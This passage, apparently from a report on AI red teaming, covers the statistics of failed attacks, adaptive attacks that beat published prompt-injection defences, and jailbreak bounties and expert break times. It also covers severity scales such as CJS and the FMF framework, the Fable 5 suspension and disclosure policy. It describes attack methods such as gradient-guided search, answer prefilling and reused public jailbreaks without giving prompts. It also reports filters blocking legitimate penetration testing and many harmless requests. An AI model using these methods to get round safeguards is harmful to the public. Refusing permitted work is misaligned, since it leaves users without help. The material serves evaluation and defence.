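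Developers deal with change partly by repeating old attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier test periods on the new model, along with new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress against the attacks in the set, but much weaker evidence about attacks invented after OpenAI compiled it.

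### What 300 failures can rule out

Suppose the testers made 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n attempts:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one attempt in a hundred would succeed. The true rate could still be high enough for a patient attacker to succeed by trying many times.

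| True chance per attempt | Chance that all 300 test attempts fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

In the middle row, the testers would probably report no successful attacks, but the attacker would probably succeed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, 300 recorded failures support a limit of about 1.3% rather than 1%.

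The calculation covers only attacks like the ones the testers sampled. Three hundred small variations on one trick are closer to a single test than to 300 separate ones. Even a large random sample can miss many working attacks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations of techniques. By the same formula, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work, which would be some 300,000 jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations.

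### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A bigger sample does not help if it contains the wrong attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences. For most of them, the developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had usually tested the defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adjusted to the defence.

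For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat it. Their programs proposed prompts, scored the results, kept the most promising and used those to write the next batch. Some used gradients to guide the search, and some used a language model to suggest changes. Others used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model itself after each score. The table gives the highest success rates from the automated attacks.

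| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case |
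| | MELON | 95% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign and rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The 12 defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

The MELON defense relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. An attack designed without knowledge of the second run succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

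More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The people collectively broke every scenario in a selected group, while the search program broke 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues did not match the effort spent by the people and the program. It still suggests that people may find successful attacks where a developer's automated attacks have found none.

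The study has limits as evidence about commercial products. The researchers mostly tested each defence on its own, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In the filter tests, the program also had access to the filter's confidence scores, which an ordinary customer would not have. But the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient judging does not explain the results. In their view, the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

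### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

A company can learn more from failed attacks if it pays strong attackers and records how long they tried. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of a pair of filters, one that checks requests and one that checks answers. The filters are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a model wrote from a list of principles about which content to allow.

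In the first test, a bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype safeguard around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic changed it. The result therefore applies to a system that the company considered impractical to deploy.

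The revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. If Anthropic had planned a five-day event, it could have reported that no attack succeeded.

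| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

These results look like a success and a failure, but they may not differ much. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady average of one per 3,700 hours, a test lasting 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time. (Hours are not really interchangeable, since attackers learn as they go and some are far better than others.)

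Anthropic points out two ways in which the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to know. The company also left its filters unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. However, a real attacker has no deadline. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

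Further testing found two broad types of attack that still got past the filters, and the company rebuilt them. In the new design, which Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, a cheap check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts, with one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. (It also places the universal jailbreak of 2025 in the bounty programme, whereas the company's original account places it in the demonstration.)

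The formula above assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to the 198,000 here, because people learn from each reply. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also not strong evidence by itself, since at the demonstration's rate, 1,700 hours of testing would produce none about 63% of the time. Comparisons provide better evidence for the new design. Reading both sides of the exchange cut successful attacks by more than half, and testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts than with any other design the company had evaluated.

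In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's filter in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Its introduction shows how quickly the list of relevant attacks can grow. Anthropic has used several versions of its filters, so the result does not prove that the attack beats the version in the 1,700-hour test.

Anthropic has also kept paying for attacks after release. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that in May 2025 the company moved its bounty participants to testing the filters on a new model, Claude Opus 4. Through its continuing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, it seeks universal jailbreaks in deployed systems. A standing offer suits a changing product better than a single test does, but a month without reports may only mean that skilled attackers were working on something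 else.

### How long experts need

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, so it compares systems by how long experts needed to break each one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's took more than seven hours and a new attack.

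This roughly 40-fold improvement is between two models in one of the best-defended subjects, so the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is too general in calling it an improvement "between model generations". The institute's report also says that basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher from the institute said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

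UK AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much companies spend on safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Later figures concern cyber attacks, so they don't continue the biology series. In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

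OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6, according to the model's system card (the safety document published with it). Penligent, a security vendor, summarises the card as saying that UK AISI, which had extensive grey-box access, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours.

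Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that remained unbroken in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Both results can be true because FAR.AI used attacks written in advance, while the institute's experts had more access and worked on versions that OpenAI was still changing. A buyer who saw only the leaderboard could easily have concluded that nobody knew how to break the model.

Reporting expert hours is more useful than reporting only "no successes", but the figure depends on the expert. A team that has broken the last three versions of a filter starts with tools and hunches that a newcomer lacks, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer. The published comparison also covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show how much the time would vary between two equally good experts.

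### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that public claims about red teaming often go beyond what the work can support. They begin with how red teaming is defined, noting that Executive Order 14110 mentioned it eight times but did not specify which risks it should cover, who should take part, what resources they need, how they should report problems or whether red teaming is enough by itself.

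They then examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, as well as the one at DEF CON. Some had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security. More often the testers were looking for "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that such a general aim would lead them to search widely. The search was not always wide, because testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and may not have tested harder subjects at all. A report of no failures would then be no evidence of how the model behaves on those harder subjects.

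Outsiders usually could not tell where this had happened, because there were no standards for disclosure. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to the publication of a full set of attacks, which numbered 38,961. Companies tended to disclose what they paid crowd workers but not what they spent on experts. Readers therefore had to trust the conclusion without being able to check the testers' ability, choice of attacks or budget. Feffer and colleagues conclude that this kind of red teaming, when offered as an answer to every worry about safety, does more to reassure regulators than to solve the problem.

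They do not say that attacking models is useless. They accept that companies may do it well in private, and they offer a list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise, including whether the testers' resources match the adversary's and how much risk is acceptable. Their six cases come from the early years of chatbots and rely on what companies chose to publish. Some later reports disclose much more. Anthropic, for instance, gave the number of attackers, their hours, the prizes, the rules for success and the grader's mistakes.

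The main reply to the charge is that a test can be worth running even if it proves nothing about safety. Anthropic's testers found weaknesses that led to a better filter. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break will stop many people who would have spent only ten minutes on it. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tried but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which gives others time to prepare.

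This is a good reason to think a test can be useful without proving safety, but it supports a smaller claim than "the system is safe", and even that claim needs evidence. One person can spend the seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and post it, after which everyone else needs only minutes, unless the developer notices and blocks it. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot block it on copies that other people already run.

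## Grading, reporting and repairing a finding

When an attack succeeds, someone has to decide how serious the finding is, whom to tell and what to change. Software security has had a routine for this for decades. The finder tells the vendor in private, the flaw receives a severity score and a catalogue number, the vendor issues a patch, and a tester repeats the attack to see whether it still works. The flaw that let the refund tool pay Ann for Ben's order would fit most of this routine. Jailbreaks fit it badly, and in June 2026 one led to a widely used model going offline even though there was no agreement on how serious the jailbreak was.

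### A severity score for the refund flaw

Many security teams grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but version 3.1 is still in use and has simpler arithmetic. Under version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions. Four concern the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what kind of account it needs, and whether a victim has to do something. Three concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

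The attack on the refund tool works over the internet from an ordinary customer account, and Ben doesn't have to do anything. It reveals no data and stops no service, but it lets Ann trigger payments she has no right to, which is a loss of integrity. Each answer has a fixed weight. If the scorer rates the loss as high and confined to the tool, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

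The sum is 6.43, which the rules round up to 6.5, a "medium" score.

One of those answers is debatable. The attack worked in only three of 20 conversations, and a scorer could treat the model's refusals as a condition outside the attacker's control, which would lower the score to 5.3. CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. A score of 6.5 seems fairer because Ann can open another conversation and try again. Trained scorers also disagree about ordinary flaws, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak.

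A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, so that vendors, researchers and scanning tools all use the same label for it. It doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is. The refund flaw probably wouldn't get a CVE number, because the retailer wrote the tool for its own shop and nobody else has to install the fix.

### Where a jailbreak does not fit

If a customer jailbreaks a shop's AI assistant into writing a threatening letter, the shop's data stays confidential, its records stay correct and its website stays up. CVSS gives an attack a score of 0 if it does no damage in any of these three categories, however easy the attack was. A scorer could count the jailbreak as a loss of integrity, but then a rude poem and working malware might get the same score, because CVSS measures harm to the attacked system and most of the harm from a jailbreak happens elsewhere.

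Jailbreaks are also hard to number in the CVE catalogue, which generally gives separate numbers to flaws that vendors can fix independently. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that has many close variants, and a new filter may stop some and miss others. If the same wording works on models from five companies, it is unclear whether the catalogue should list one flaw or five.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, avoids the question of harm by scoring the technique. It adds up weighted shares, each between 0 and 1:

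score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the answers)

A technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The score is useful for ranking techniques, but the formula has no term for what an attacker could do with the answers.

### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

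In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes what followed. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off public access entirely. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

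Anthropic and the administration described different aspects of the jailbreak. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which concerns how many requests it worked on, and said that the evidence for it was only verbal. The administration said that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Neither description covers what an attacker could do with the jailbreak that they could not do already.

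Everyone involved needed to know whether this jailbreak mattered, because they already had reason to expect that skilled people would break the model. As CNAS notes, Anthropic's own model card for Fable 5 reported that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and had extended it to longer tasks with tools within days.

The jailbreak's severity depended on whether Fable 5 had produced anything that other public models would not give freely. If researchers had used the jailbreak to find software flaws that several unrestricted models could also find, it added little to what an attacker could already do. The government had more reason for alarm if no other model could find those flaws. Testers could have checked by giving other models the same tasks, but CNAS's account mentions no such comparison. On 26 June, with the model offline, it still described the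 severity as contested.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 3 July. Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber filters should and should not block, which repeatedly compares Fable 5 with other models. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but it considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix those that many models can already find. This principle is sensible for a developer that serves both attackers and defenders, but it is also the one under which a disputed jailbreak is most likely to look minor.

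### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Along with the list, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and lists Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak, among the companies helping to draft it.

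The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many kinds of target and task it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The first and third axes concern different skills. A jailbreak may require great skill with language models and produce work that impresses a professional hacker, or it may be trivial to use and help only beginners. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If the model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

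The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but may not lower it. Scoring stops at CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

Above zero, simply adding the scores can give odd results. A jailbreak with a small capability gain and top marks on the other axes could outscore one that helps experts do something new but takes skill to use. Being able to raise the level partly corrects this, because a single severe output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

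### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They closely follow Anthropic's axes, and each factor gets a score from 0 to 3.

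The Forum gives capability gain more control over the result. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new cannot be rated severe, even if it is well known and anyone can use it. If a jailbreak unlocks something dangerous, it cannot be rated trivial just because few people could find it.

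In an invented case, a tester discovers a wording that makes the retailer's assistant search other companies' shop software for security flaws. The assistant finds one type of flaw that no public scanner or other available model can find. Anyone could paste the wording into the chat window, but the tester needed three weeks of specialist work to discover it and has told only the developer. Six months later, someone has posted the wording online, and another company has released a free model that finds the same flaws when asked. The scores below are one plausible way to apply the factors.

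| Factor | On discovery | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |

The jailbreak's overall rating should drop to the bottom of the scale because an attacker no longer needs it, even though it has become much easier to obtain.

The refund flaw's CVSS score of 6.5, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether other shops have worse refund tools, and it will still be 6.5 six months later if nobody has repaired the tool. The Forum's framework would not rate this flaw, since Ann gains money but no ability to attack computers. The invented jailbreak scores 0 under CVSS because it does no damage to the retailer's own systems. A test report on the assistant may need both kinds of score, but the retailer should not sort them into a single list.

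CNAS proposes a scheme for governments that uses many of the same factors under other names. It grades a jailbreak by how many requests and domains it works for, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. It also grades depth, meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task with tools. The industry schemes do not treat depth as a separate factor. Depth matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps, so a jailbreak that stops working after one answer may be of little use.

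Under the CNAS proposal, the government could ask the developer to patch the jailbreak, correct its safeguards more generally, restrict the model to users with verified identities, or cut off public access, depending on the severity rating. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted before anyone had agreed on a rating.

### A baseline that moves

One difficulty with rating jailbreaks by capability gain is that the same model behaviour can get different ratings at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been rated severe, on the assumption that nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

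Anthropic presents the moving baseline as a feature, and it is partly right. A rating should reflect how urgently people need to act, and help with a flaw that every scanner detects is not urgent. CVSS also lets scorers adjust a rating for current threats. But with a moving baseline, a rating is close to meaningless without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and someone has to repeat the comparison whenever a capable model comes out.

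Choosing which existing tools to compare a finding against is harder still. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of this baseline an open question, and more than a year later the Forum built a rating system that depends on one. Nobody disputes that the baseline should include a public scanner, but it is less clear whether it should include a weaker model that attackers can easily jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, and FAR.AI's cheapest universal jailbreaks cost less than a restaurant meal for two. If jailbroken models count as existing tools, a break in a well-defended model adds less to what attackers can already do, so it gets a lower rating.

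This would let one careless developer lower the severity ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks by releasing a capable model with poor safeguards, even though the release made the world more dangerous. Each rating would correctly measure what that jailbreak added, but anyone who used the ratings to track the overall danger would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

### Limited scope and self-grading

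Both industry schemes cover only cyber misuse, so they don't apply to a jailbreak that produces help with a biological weapon, a threatening letter or a sexual picture of a real person. Anthropic also leaves fraud and scams outside its cyber filters unless they involve malware or another cyber element. The argument for starting with cyber misuse is that capability gain is easier to measure there. A tester can run a model and a set of scanners on the same software and count the flaws that only the model finds. Nobody can safely test whether instructions for a biological weapon work, so a score for capability gain would depend on expert opinion.

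A more serious problem is that developers grade the flaws in their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by two researchers who have reported jailbreaks themselves, complains that developers judge submissions by private rubrics and have reasons to understate their severity, since companies like to advertise models that withstood outside testing. One company might give its top grade to a flaw that barely interests another. Gleave has a professional interest in independent testing because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

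A published scale helps because outsiders can apply the same factors and challenge the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft for this reason and want equivalents for other dangerous subjects. They also propose that an independent expert hear appeals, and that developers publish how often their leadership overrules the expert. CNAS would go further by having CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on models across the industry. That would provide the comparison missing from public accounts of the Fable 5 dispute, but the grading would be done by a government that had just taken one side in that dispute.

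The Forum is accepting comments on its framework until 21 December 2026. It also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks, which should show whether independent scorers reach similar ratings.

### Patches and probabilities

The retailer can remove its refund flaw by adding the missing permission check, but a developer can only make a jailbreak less likely to work, by retraining the model on examples of the attack or adding a filter. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). An attacker could succeed by repeating the same wording if the remaining attempts get through at random, but would need a new variant if the filter blocks that wording every time. The 99% figure doesn't measure how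 well the filter blocks variants that Anthropic had not thought of.

The repair also blocks some legitimate requests, which a software patch usually avoids. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in which its filters also stop requests that merely resemble the ones it wants to block. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filters are meant to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, at least until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users, so Fable 5 may refuse to help the consultant who tests the retailer's shop. They also stop a large fraction of lower-risk requests that the company would prefer to allow.

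Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a small error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. For example, a filter might catch 99% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of harmless requests. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, it blocks 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

A retest of a jailbreak repair has to measure both how often new variants of the attack succeed and how many harmless requests the system now refuses, because a developer could get a perfect score on the first measure alone by making the system refuse everything.

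Developers disagree about how hard these repairs are. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme partly because, it says, fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks, since blocking a known one may take days, but making a model resist those that nobody has invented yet is an unsolved research problem.

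### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Some known jailbreaks still work on later models. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, through the developer's paid interface. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks.

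| Attack | What the attacker must control | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | The user's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | The user's message and the system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Both of these and the answer's opening | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first attack is the most troubling because it took the researchers almost no work. Someone had already posted it on social media for use against DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

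The report does not give the number of requests or explain how the researchers judged the answers, so a difference of 0.4 points between attacks means little. But a gap between 0% and almost 100% is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards did not fix the known weakness. Their test cannot show whether the company tried to fix it.

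A routine retest would have caught this before release. The developer could have run public jailbreaks for the old model on the new one and treated each success as a failed repair, as OpenAI does with its earlier jailbreaks.

DeepSeek could still put a filter around the version it hosts, but not around the copies that other people have downloaded. Vendors of ordinary software have a related problem with customers who never install updates, but those customers usually want to be safe. Someone who runs a model to misuse it has no reason to install a better safeguard.

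### Whom to tell, and when

In coordinated disclosure of software flaws, the finder agrees to keep a flaw secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the vendor prepares a fix, and then both can publish. If a flaw affects several vendors' products, a coordinator can inform them all, as the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done since 1988.

Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed works only if the fix ends the need for secrecy, and a jailbreak may never have such a fix. Even if a filter blocks 99% of attempts, publishing the exact wording helps people look for variants that pass. If the same wording works on another company's model, publishing it after the first company's repair exposes the second company's model. FAR.AI's policy, as Struppek and colleagues describe it, is to tell developers about flaws they can patch and to share unpatched or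 unpatchable ones with the wider community, so that companies and policymakers can decide what to do. This is defensible for an open-weight model because waiting would not produce a fix, but it makes the amount of detail published important.

Another exercise at DEF CON, in August 2024, tried a form of disclosure that did not depend on a fix. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme judged their reports and paid cash bounties when a report showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. A participant could therefore earn a bounty by showing that the documentation misled users about the model's purpose, capabilities or risks.

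Judging a finding against the developer's documentation suits generators better than demanding a patch, because a developer can correct the documentation even if it cannot remove the behaviour. It also gives outsiders a fixed claim to test. If the developer has documented that the model sometimes gives bad answers, a single bad answer does not contradict that claim, so a reporter has to show a pattern. The method's weakness is that a developer can settle many reports by adding another warning.

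*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, so that developers can reproduce and sort submissions, and rules of engagement for the people who submit them. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. A useful jailbreak report would state the model version, settings, number of attempts, success rate and how the finder judged success.

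### The 2026 criticism of jailbreak disclosure

More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most of this did not exist. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks the company had already fixed, unless it gave express consent. The terms also left it unclear whether a researcher could warn a second developer whose model had the same weakness.

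Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. SpaceXAI directed reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directed users to buttons inside its products, which collect complaints about individual answers and provide no space to describe a jailbreak method.

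Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They object to secrecy with no end date, which continues to protect the company's reputation after it has stopped protecting the public. They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because they fear a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. A small team with too many reports could also fail to respond, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

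The Fable 5 episode produced the main exception. Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model, and anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, noting that Anthropic kept its stricter rules for biological and chemical jailbreaks, where the potential harm is at least as great. The greater danger of publishing details of a biological jailbreak could also explain the difference, but it would justify withholding only those details, not the fact that the jailbreak exists.

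They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. It would also publish how long each company took to make repairs. Parts of this are beginning to appear. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks, though the public doesn't know how much they use it. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

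Testers also need to know that reporting a finding will not get them into trouble. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and a company that promises not to pursue security researchers may exclude jailbreaks from the promise. The penetration tester who attacks the refund tool has written authorisation before starting, while someone who stumbles on a jailbreak in a public chatbot has none. The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues propose would help that person, but a developer can waive only its own claims, not those of another developer whose model the person tries next. It also cannot authorise anyone to generate images that are illegal to make.

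## Should AI red teaming become a branch of security testing?

Security testers have long had procedures for authorising attacks and reporting what they find, so some researchers argue that people who attack AI models to test them should join the security testers instead of developing their own procedures. Others reply that a dangerous answer or a demeaning picture differs from a security breach. Some also complain that both kinds of tester arrive too late to ask whether anyone should have built the system.

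### The argument for joining

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, in which a team imitates a real intruder. Three of the seven had earlier helped write *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which made the charge of "security theater", and joining the two fields is their remedy. They reason as follows:

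- Attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether it is a model or a web server. A team that tests only one of these is not imitating an attacker.
- AI products are mostly software. A chatbot or a self-driving car has one or more models inside many layers of ordinary code, and weaknesses often come from the way the layers interact.
- Security testing already has rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, coordinated disclosure and shared tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Extending these would be quicker and cheaper than building replacements.
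- Security testers have adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

Sinha and colleagues want security teams to bring in people who understand models, and AI teams to bring in people who understand networks. Making AI red teaming a branch of security testing would therefore not put consultants who have never used a language model in charge.

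EchoLeak supports the claim about weak parts, because the attack exploited both the model and a browser rule. Sinha and colleagues add that safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, and that a system with insecure parts can still be secure if the right controls surround them. In the retailer's repaired refund tool, for example, the model is still easy to mislead but can no longer pay Ann for Ben's order.

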